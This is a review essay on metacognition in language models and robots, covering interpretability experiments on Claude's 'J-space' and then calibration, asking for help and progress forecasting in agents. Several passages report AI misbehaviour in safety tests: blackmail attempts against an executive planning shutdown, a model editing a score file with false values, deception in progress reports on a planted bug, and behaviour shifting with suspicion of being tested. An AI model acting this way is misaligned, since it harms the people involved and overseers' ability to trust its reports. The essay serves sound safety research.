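Suppose a model is processing the token at position $t$, and a researcher slightly changes one number in its activation vector at layer $\ell$. The vectors at the last layer will change too, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in the later vector changes for each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for 1,000 short passages and averaged them over passages and positions:

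$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on the context. A representation of "spider" might make the model write "eight" in one passage and "web" in another, but in both it makes the model more likely to write "spider".

To apply the lens to a new activation vector $h_\ell$, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$, which estimates its effect on the last layer. The researcher then multiplies the result by $W_U$, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last vector into a score for every token:

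$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. In a toy model with only two numbers in each vector and no rescaling, the calculation might be

$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

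If the row of $W_U$ for "spider" is (1, 1) and the row for "ant" is (1, −1), "spider" scores 4.5 and "ant" scores 0.5. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the lens would give "spider" a probability of 98 per cent. For a real model, the lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and researchers look at the top of the list.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues treat each layer as though it were the last, which is the Jacobian lens calculation without $J_\ell$. The two methods agree near the end of the network, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results at earlier layers.

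The lens assigns each token a direction $v_i$ in the activations at each layer. There are more tokens than there are numbers in a vector, so a researcher could reconstruct any activation vector by combining enough of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything that a few of them can produce:

$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens, usually 25 or fewer, and $c_i$ is the strength of each token. The J-space component of an activation vector is the sum of this form that is closest to the vector. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations and has readable content only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network.

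### Swapping one concept for another

The words in the J-space might only mirror decisions that the model makes elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Gurnee and colleagues tested it by removing the part of the activations along one word's direction, adding an equal amount along another's, and leaving everything else unchanged. Claude chose soccer when asked to think of a sport and then name it, but answered "rugby" when they swapped "soccer" for "rugby" in this way.

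That result is not very surprising, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output. A harder test uses concepts that the model needs but never outputs. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

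Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude used the concept before it computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without affecting any intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a pattern for each unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part redirected the answer 61 per cent of the time, although that part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation. Swapping the remainder redirected it 28 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

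Swaps can also change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before Claude wrote any of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

A workspace should also make the same item available to different processes. Replacing "France" with "China" in Claude's J-space changed its answers about the country's capital, main language and continent to match. Swaps worked best with countries, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials, but failed in all 48 trials with numbers. Overall, they worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. A swap adds only as much of the new concept as it removes of the old one, so it does little when the old concept is barely present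 in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way the lens misses.

Independent evidence is mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported and a clearer effect on a multilingual task. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda says this could be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was less capable.

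When Qwen was given two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. A model might find the capital of the country that makes champagne by combining "French" with "capital city", without first identifying France. Nanda still finds the evidence from Claude convincing and believes that models have some internal space for intermediate results. But the best evidence that altering an intermediate step changes the answer comes from Anthropic's models, whose activations outsiders can't examine.

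### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The table shows how its answers changed.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
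| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, so its presence there doesn't show that Claude was using it. The researchers made the swap only at the words of the question, so the passage itself still contained information about the language. Claude seems to have used that information when it continued the text, but not when it answered questions about it.

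Information can also enter the J-space when a task requires it. A model that continues text with fixed line lengths has to track how many characters it has used. While Claude continued such text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked Claude for the number of characters in a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. Claude had the information in both cases but depended on the J-space only when asked to report it.

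The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words Claude was about to say, so that the removal would not simply stop it from speaking. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. It became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

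In one experiment, the J-space helped Claude hold back a response. The researchers gave Claude a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. Removing another country from those layers had much less effect. Claude therefore seems to use an early representation of the likely answer to suppress that answer. This is a form of control, but it doesn't require Claude to monitor its own tendency to say "France", because the representation is of the country.

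### How closely this resembles a global workspace

The J-space has some of the connections that a workspace would need. Within the layers where it is active, the network's next processing step amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some attention heads, which carry information between token positions, specialise in copying J-space content. When the researchers switched off the 1 per cent of heads that copied this content best, Claude's rate of reporting injected concepts fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate.

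The J-space also has a limited capacity. About 25 directions are active at once, but many represent related words. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any point across all layers, and only one or two in a single layer. Claude could keep two topics in mind while copying a sentence. But when it had to do mental arithmetic while thinking about a topic, the correct result appeared in the J-space in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when it did only the arithmetic.

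Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the experiments, conclude that the J-space meets their condition for global availability (C1). Their exchanges with the Anthropic team led to new tests. In one, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content made it harder for Claude to predict the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

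Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are more cautious. In their contribution to the *External commentary*, they distinguish three claims. The first is that a model has a set of widely usable representations. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that determine what enters and what effects it has. The third is that the stream is a global workspace in the full sense, connecting specialised modules that otherwise work separately. They think the evidence strongly supports the first claim and is suggestive but inconclusive for the second. Gurnee and colleagues say that they found no clearly separate modules and do not know what determines which representations enter the J-space.

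Shea and Frith's workspace is useful because the system for reaching and the system for social judgement can't access each other's results. If a language model isn't divided into such modules, sharing information may be less of a problem. Butlin and colleagues point out that it is then unclear whether a stream of widely usable representations would integrate and coordinate processes as a workspace does in the theory.

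The brain's workspace also depends on recurrent activity, in which signals repeatedly travel back to earlier stages, whereas information within a language model only moves forward through the layers. If the model detects a problem near the end of the network, this can't change how its earlier layers process the current word. It can affect how they process later words only if the model writes something that it then processes as input. Dehaene and Naccache accept that a model's many layers and the text it produces can partly make up for the lack of recurrence.

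They also point out that Claude has no body with a location or signals of pleasure and pain, and no lasting episodic memory, since a conversation doesn't change its weights. They make these points about Claude's sense of self, but both also limit what we can learn about coordination from the experiments. Almost all the tests used short pieces of text, so Claude did not have to move, notice the consequences and adjust its next movement. Claude also can't learn from a mistake in one conversation to be more careful in the next unless something outside the model keeps a record.

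### Signs that Claude monitors itself

None of the experiments so far requires self-monitoring, because the concepts "spider", "France" and "fight" are all about the task. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations of Claude's own behaviour by comparing the finished model with its base model, which had learned only to predict text. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant, made a considerable difference.

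In one comparison, when Claude played characters such as a demon or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the J-space just before it replied, but not when it was acting as Claude, and never prominently in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as Claude noting that its reply will differ from what it would normally say. Claude could also have recognised from the instructions that the conversation was fiction, which would be a fact about the conversation rather than about Claude. But the same words also appeared in transcripts where an assistant gradually drifted out of character over a long conversation, which this explanation accounts for less well.

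#### An objection that Claude doesn't voice

The researchers next made Claude act against its preferences. They asked it to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people disagree, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When Claude clearly preferred one, they began its reply with the other. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space. It was much weaker in the base model, and weaker when the researchers had filled in Claude's preferred option, a factual error or a choice clearly wrong for some other person.

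Claude hardly ever expressed this objection. In 88 per cent of cases it argued for the option it had not wanted, and in 11 per cent it ended its reply. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the option was a factual error or a wrong choice for someone else, Claude argued for it only 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise corrected itself or stopped.

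This looks like monitoring without control, but there are two reasons to hesitate. First, "BUT" may not be an assessment of Claude's own choice. The lens finds words that the model is inclined to say, and "but" is a natural word after a statement that conflicts with one's other views. The conflict could therefore affect Claude's next words without Claude representing that it has chosen something it dislikes.

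The second is that Claude may have had no reason to change course. The questions had no correct answer, and a helpful assistant may reasonably defend either side. Its behaviour would be a failure of control only if it had been trying to express its own view. The researchers also don't report removing "BUT" to see what happened, so we can't tell whether the signal influenced something subtler than the choice of side, such as how strongly Claude argued, or had no effect.

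#### Words for failure

In the third experiment, Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden topic appeared in its J-space. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials across 40 topics, compared with 17 per cent in the base model. "Damn" appeared in 82 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the base model. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the topic.

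This is the most interesting of the three experiments because Claude copied the same sentence whether or not it kept the topic out of mind, so monitoring the failure would require information from its activations. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call the result a trace of metacognition, but note that they did not show that the failure caused the words. The instruction alone might have caused them, since many texts describe how people who try not to think of something usually fail.

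The design makes these explanations hard to separate. The topic entered the J-space in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to compare with the failures. The researchers could create successes by removing the topic from the J-space while keeping the instruction. If the words for failure then disappeared, they would depend on Claude's internal state. If they remained, Claude would be representing a failure that had not occurred. Telling Claude that a topic was irrelevant kept the topic out of the J-space more effectively than forbidding it, so the researchers could also compare trials with that wording.

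Even if the failure does cause the words, the words did not help Claude suppress the topic. Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space's contents "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring, which they label C2. They find it striking that the base model seems to have the workspace (C1) without the self-monitoring, which fits their view that C1 can exist without C2.

#### Descriptions of experience

Claude's descriptions of its own experience also depend on the J-space. When the researchers removed some of the J-space's content, Claude still wrote fluently about what it was like to be itself, but its language became flat and mechanical. Its descriptions of someone waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so the change in Claude's self-descriptions is not good evidence that they reported its own states.

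### Do these representations affect what Claude does?

In another experiment, removing an unspoken assessment did change Claude's behaviour. Claude played an email assistant that discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space early on, and Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers removed these and related words from the J-space, Claude said that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of trials, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

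Claude's suspicion that the situation was staged therefore appears to have contributed to its good behaviour, although Claude still declined in most trials without that suspicion. Nanda suggests a more mundane possibility, that removing the directions for words such as "test" and "fictional" makes it harder for Claude to *write* them in its reasoning, which affects what it does next. Nanda thinks some real effect probably remains. In either case, Claude is assessing its circumstances, which would help it decide how to act but not judge how reliable its own processing was.

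Some words in the J-space may be part of a plan instead of a check on it. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. "Manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false values. A model that sets out to produce convincing false data needs to represent that the data are false, so the word doesn't show that Claude was evaluating its own conduct.

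#### Counterfactual reflection training

If Claude reasons with representations of things that it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They added a question to each of 10,000 partly completed tasks, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. Haiku 4.5 wrote a reflection in response to each question with the help of ethical principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The researchers then trained Haiku to produce these reflections without the principles. They trained it only on the reflections, not on how to carry out the tasks.

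Two sets of tests measured deception without asking the model to reflect. The first had it act as an agent that had planted a software bug after failing to find a real one, then asked it for a progress report. The second gave it a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Scores range from 0 for openly disclosing the deception to 1 for actively carrying it out.

| Model | Reporting a planted bug | Hidden instructions to deceive |
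|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, with ethics words removed from the J-space | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, with ethics words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space during these tests. Removing such words undid nearly all of the improvement on the planted bugs but only part of the improvement on the hidden instructions. In the hidden-instruction tests, removing them also made the original model more deceptive, so some of the effect there was not specific to the training.

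Nanda finds the method impressive but doubts that it is much evidence for the theory behind it, because people could have arrived at the same training from other accounts of how language models work. The removal test is more informative than the improvement because it links the new J-space content to the behaviour.

It is less clear that the trained model monitors itself. The training tasks included some in which the model had already misbehaved, some in which it might be about to, and others chosen at random. It may have learned to think about honesty in any task of this kind, whatever it had done so far. That would improve its behaviour as a general reminder would, without self-monitoring. Self-monitoring would require the representation to differ depending on whether the model had planted a bug, and that difference to affect its next action. Even then, the model could have learned about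 the bug from the transcript rather than from its internal state.

### Does the J-space carry a confidence signal?

Shea and Frith predict that each item in a workspace comes with a level of confidence. Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment that tests this. They don't compare the J-space when Claude is right and when it is wrong, or ask whether anything there predicts how likely its answer is to be correct. Dehaene and Naccache call for research on whether the J-space encodes Claude's confidence, its errors and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. They mention the words for failure as something similar, but those words concern an instruction that Claude could not follow and don't indicate how far it should trust an answer.

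One experiment shows why a confidence signal would be useful. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, where the J-space becomes active, the activations moved close to those for one country or the other. Even when the blend was balanced, Claude usually settled on one country, and which one depended on the sentence.

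A process that received only the result would get nearly the same "France" whether the blend was almost even or clearly favored France. Shea and Frith, and Dehaene and colleagues, both expect a workspace to lose information in this way. But the experiment measured only how close the activations were to each of the two countries, so it would not have detected any uncertainty that Claude may have recorded along some other direction.

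Gurnee and colleagues briefly discuss recent theories in which a second-order representation points to a first-order one and marks how reliable it is. They think the J-space mostly works differently, because it restates information as words. But they suggest that words such as "fake" or "imagine" might label information held elsewhere in the model. When Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results in one safety test, "fake" and "injection" appeared in its J-space, and its reply ignored the results. A label like this could help a system decide what to rely on, but it describes the source of the information, and Claude could correctly judge whether a source was fake and still misread what it said.

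The lens is also poorly suited to finding the kind of confidence signal Shea and Frith describe, because it produces a list of words without showing how they relate. If "France", "Germany" and "unsure" appeared together, a reader couldn't tell which country Claude was unsure about, or whether it was unsure about something else. Shea and Frith's proposal depends on confidence being linked to a particular item, because a process can't weigh two items correctly without information about which one is doubtful.

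The closest thing to such a signal so far comes from the replication on Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, so the lens can pick up more complex ideas. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed that phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared when the model processed an ambiguous line, such as the first line of a poem that could also have been ordinary prose. Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The phrases became much rarer when the researchers added text that made the meaning clear. Preliminary evidence suggests that the phrases help the model work out what kind of text it is reading, which would make them a signal of uncertainty that affects later processing. They could mean that the sentence is unclear, or that the model has not yet settled on a reading of it. To distinguish between these, researchers would need sentences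 that are clear to most readers but that Qwen fails to understand.

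## Self-assessment in agents and robots over many steps

A person tells a household robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example because the instruction is ambiguous and the wrong choice could start a fire. The robot has to decide whether it can see the bowls well enough, which plans it can carry out, whether to think for longer, whether to ask which bowl the person means, and finally whether the job is done.

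In the delegation games, a model had to judge only one answer at a time, but small risks add up over many steps. A robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 60 per cent of the time, so it can be right to trust its next step and still be too confident that it will finish the task.

### Looking again

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks again when its first observation is unreliable. It combines a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, with a conventional planner. For each action, the planner has a list of conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that should follow. To pick up a cup from a table, for instance, the robot needs an empty hand, and afterwards it should be holding the cup.

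Before each action, the system turns every condition into five differently worded questions, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?", and asks the model all five about the same image. If the answers disagree, the robot moves to get a better view. If they agree, the system asks the model whether the view is good enough, and the robot moves if it isn't. After the action, the system checks its effects in the same way. When a check fails, the system corrects its record of the scene and makes a new plan.

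The robot succeeded in 88 of 100 trials on tasks such as cutting a lemon, and 72 of the trials involved something unexpected. Two other systems succeeded 76 and 69 times, but they differed from the robot's system in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra looks contributed. A simulation tested the checks separately, without letting the robot choose new viewpoints. The average success rate was 66.5 per cent with both kinds of check, 53.0 per cent when the system checked only effects, and 41.5 per cent when it checked only conditions.

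Asking concrete questions such as "Is the robot holding the cup?" worked better than asking whether the robot had succeeded or could perform the next action. The model therefore helped most when it answered first-order questions about the world. The information about reliability came from the surrounding program, which calculated how much the model's answers disagreed. Like repeated sampling, this method misses any mistake the model makes consistently.

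Other recent systems plan with uncertainty instead of trying to remove it first. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a system that gets probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model and plans for several possible states of the world, such as a bowl being in the cabinet or somewhere else.

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a planner that can also detect when its list of possibilities is inadequate. A language model proposes hypotheses about where things are and gives each a probability, and each observation eliminates some of them. Suppose an object has a 60 per cent chance of being in the cabinet, 30 per cent in the dishwasher and 10 per cent in the oven. If the cabinet and dishwasher are empty, only 10 per cent of the original probability remains.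 When the remainder falls below a threshold, the model generates new hypotheses. The robot in *Seeing is Believing* (2025) uses a simpler trigger and replans after a surprise, such as finding something in a drawer it had assumed was empty.

Uncertainty can also lead a robot to abandon a movement. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a monitor for a robot that carries out movements in chunks. When the variance within a chunk becomes high, the monitor lowers the current plan's score and the robot switches to the next best plan. This raised success at packing a drawer from 67.5 to 74.0 per cent without retraining. However, the monitor needed calibration by hand for each task, and the extra computation limits its use in real time.

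### Choosing a plan within reach

A robot can see a bowl clearly without knowing whether it can lift it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before making their estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were better at this than weaker ones, but more capable Llama and GPT models were not.

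Newer models can also underestimate their abilities. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reported quick tests of the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Without the system prompt that normally identifies them, the models could identify their family but not their version. When asked to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, a model from a lighter tier.

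Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model found out when its training data ended and assumed it had been released after that date. Anyone who knew the date could have drawn the same conclusion. Variengien suggests that even after training on huge numbers of difficult tasks, models may base their ideas about themselves more on what they have read about earlier models than on their own behaviour.

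These results are compatible with the findings of overconfidence because the two concern different estimates. A model could rate its general ability at the level of last year's models and still expect to fix almost any bug it sees.

### Thinking longer

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action with its own costs and benefits, an approach known as metareasoning. On their rule, an agent should think further only if it expects its decision to improve by more than the thinking costs:

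$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a \mid \text{result})\right] - \max_a U(a) > C$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value the agent expects from action $a$ given what it knows now, $U(a \mid \text{result})$ is the value it would expect from $a$ after more thought, and $C$ is the value it loses by thinking longer. If no result could change the agent's choice, more thought has no value to it, even if it would learn a lot.

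Suppose an agent can accept or decline contracts that each pay it $1 if it completes a task and cost it $1 if it fails. Declining is free, and the agent can complete half of the tasks. For 20 cents, it can think a task through before deciding. When it does, it predicts success on 90 per cent of the tasks it can complete and 20 per cent of those it can't.

An agent that knows it has a 50 per cent chance of success expects to break even if it accepts a contract straight away. If it thinks first and accepts only after a favourable verdict, it expects to make 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 dollars before paying for the thinking. Thinking costs 20 cents, which leaves an expected profit of 15 cents, so the agent should think first.

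An agent that overestimates its chance of success at 90 per cent expects to make 80 cents by accepting immediately. Even after an unfavourable verdict, it would put its chance at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or 53 per cent, and still accept. Thinking couldn't change its decision, so it accepts without thinking. The table compares four agents whose true chance of success is 50 per cent.

| Agent's estimate of its chance | Expected profit without thinking | Expected gain from thinking | What it does | Actual average profit |
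|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 cents | 2 cents | Declines everything | 0 cents |
| 50% | 0 cents | 35 cents | Thinks first | 15 cents |
| 70% | 40 cents | 17 cents | Accepts everything | 0 cents |
| 90% | 80 cents | 0 cents | Accepts everything | 0 cents |

All four agents follow the rule correctly, but the three with the wrong estimate don't check their ability, so they miss the chance to discover the error. Underestimating has the same effect here as overestimating, except that the agent turns down work it could have done.

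The rule is hard to apply exactly, because working out the value of further thought also takes thought. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) uses a simplified version to decide whether a robot should look more closely. Another look is worthwhile when

$$\text{uncertainty} > \frac{\text{cost of looking}}{\text{information gain}}$$

With a cost of 0.1 and an information gain of 0.5, the robot would look again whenever its uncertainty was above 0.2. But information is useful only if it could change what the robot does. If the robot knows which bowl is plastic but isn't sure whether it is blue or green, a closer look would give it information it doesn't need.

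The contracts in the example have the same stakes as those Barkan and colleagues offered to real models. Their models could not pay to think first, but they could learn from experience, because each model received nine offers in a row and could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success and some aversion to risk, but those estimates were too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more selective, accepting only about half of the offers from the fifth contract onwards, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Every model still overestimated its chances after the ninth contract.

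Claude's ability to distinguish the tasks it could do from those it couldn't had not improved, but it used that ability by accepting fewer contracts. A model that accepts half of the contracts at random breaks even, while one that accepts half and succeeds on 70 per cent of them makes an average of 20 cents per offer. A model doesn't need access to its internal state to lower its estimate after a run of failures, since an outsider could read the same record.

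### Asking for help

More thinking won't help a robot if only the person knows which bowl they meant. In Ren and colleagues' system, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and a program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. The program keeps the options whose probability is above a threshold, and if more than one remains, the robot asks the person to choose.

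To set the threshold, the researchers use a technique called conformal prediction. They collect 400 example scenarios and record the probability $\hat f$ that the model gives to the correct option in each. They turn this into a score, $1 - \hat f$, that is high when the model did badly. For a target success rate of 85 per cent, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number 341, which is 0.85 × 401 rounded up. If that score is $\hat q$, the set of options to keep in a new situation $x$ is

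$$C(x) = \{\,y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}$$

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8, which makes the threshold 20 per cent. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55 per cent and the metal bowl 30 per cent, the robot asks. If it gives them 75 and 12 per cent, and every other option less, the robot picks up the plastic bowl. As long as new situations resemble the examples, the correct option will be in the set at least 85 per cent of the time. In practice, Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter so they could reuse the same 400 examples.

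A guarantee for each step would not be enough for a longer task. If each step's set has an 85 per cent chance of containing the correct option, the chance that all the sets do over five independent steps is only 44 per cent. The researchers therefore scored each example sequence by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, and set the threshold from those scores.

They compared this method with a simpler rule that adds options until their total probability reaches a set level. When a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, it succeeded in 74 per cent of trials with the conformal threshold and 72 per cent with the simpler rule. It asked for help at 58 per cent of steps with the threshold and 72 per cent with the simpler rule. A robot that never asked succeeded in 38 per cent of trials. The models were from 2023, and even with the threshold the robot needed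 help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. In simulation, the method that worked worst was having the model list the plausible options itself instead of using its probabilities.

The method doesn't need the model's probabilities to be accurate, because it compensates for poor self-assessment by asking for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. With it, the system still met the 85 per cent target on kitchen tasks, but needed help 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the main model, Google's PaLM 2.

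The guarantee covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the robot has described the scene correctly and can carry out the action, and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen, the robot chose an acceptable action 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. Checks like those of Oloo and colleagues can catch some of these failures, but without a statistical guarantee.

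### Judging progress

An agent partway through a task could use an estimate of its chance of success to decide whether to continue, start again or get help. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast their success after every step of 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their forecasts got better at separating future successes from failures, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete. Later, their confidence also rose on tasks they would fail, and their forecasts ended up less informative than at the start. For most of the OpenAI models, the forecasts became more informative. Models that reason at length were no better at forecasting than the others.

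In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 100 harder programming tasks. Separate agents running on the same model made the forecasts, and they could read the work so far but not run code. The table shows their average forecasts during the work and after they reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | After the patch |
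|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work and rose again once the patch was finished. It fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so a harness that stopped work whenever the forecast dropped below 40 per cent would abandon many attempts that would have succeeded. At 75 per cent of the steps, Claude's forecasts separated successes from failures hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.52). Gemini's forecasts did improve, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

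Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts. The model states its confidence $c$ at every step of a task. When the task ends, the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and every step earns a reward of

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is 30 per cent, a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while 0.9 scores only 0.43.

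Hathidara first trained and tested the model on recorded attempts at text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table gives the AUROC of the model's confidence.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Using only step number and output length | After training, with those two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
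| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training helped, but in two of the three environments, a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained model. An agent still searching for a mug after 40 steps is probably going to fail, and the step count is enough to predict that. The last column shows that the model also learned something beyond what step number and output length capture.

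Hathidara then trained the model while it carried out live tasks, and compared several attempts at the same task. From its first step, the trained model could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. Recognising difficult tasks looks more like what Yax and colleagues call third-person metacognition, because an outsider could also learn which tasks the model tends to fail. This ability is enough for deciding which tasks to take on, but an agent deciding whether to abandon an attempt needs to know how that attempt is going.

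### Knowing when the task is done

Seeing a finished piece of work can make a reviewer overconfident. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45 per cent chance of success, because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. The reviewer that saw the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82 per cent, but the patch failed. For all three models, forecasts made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the result, although the differences were within the margin of error.

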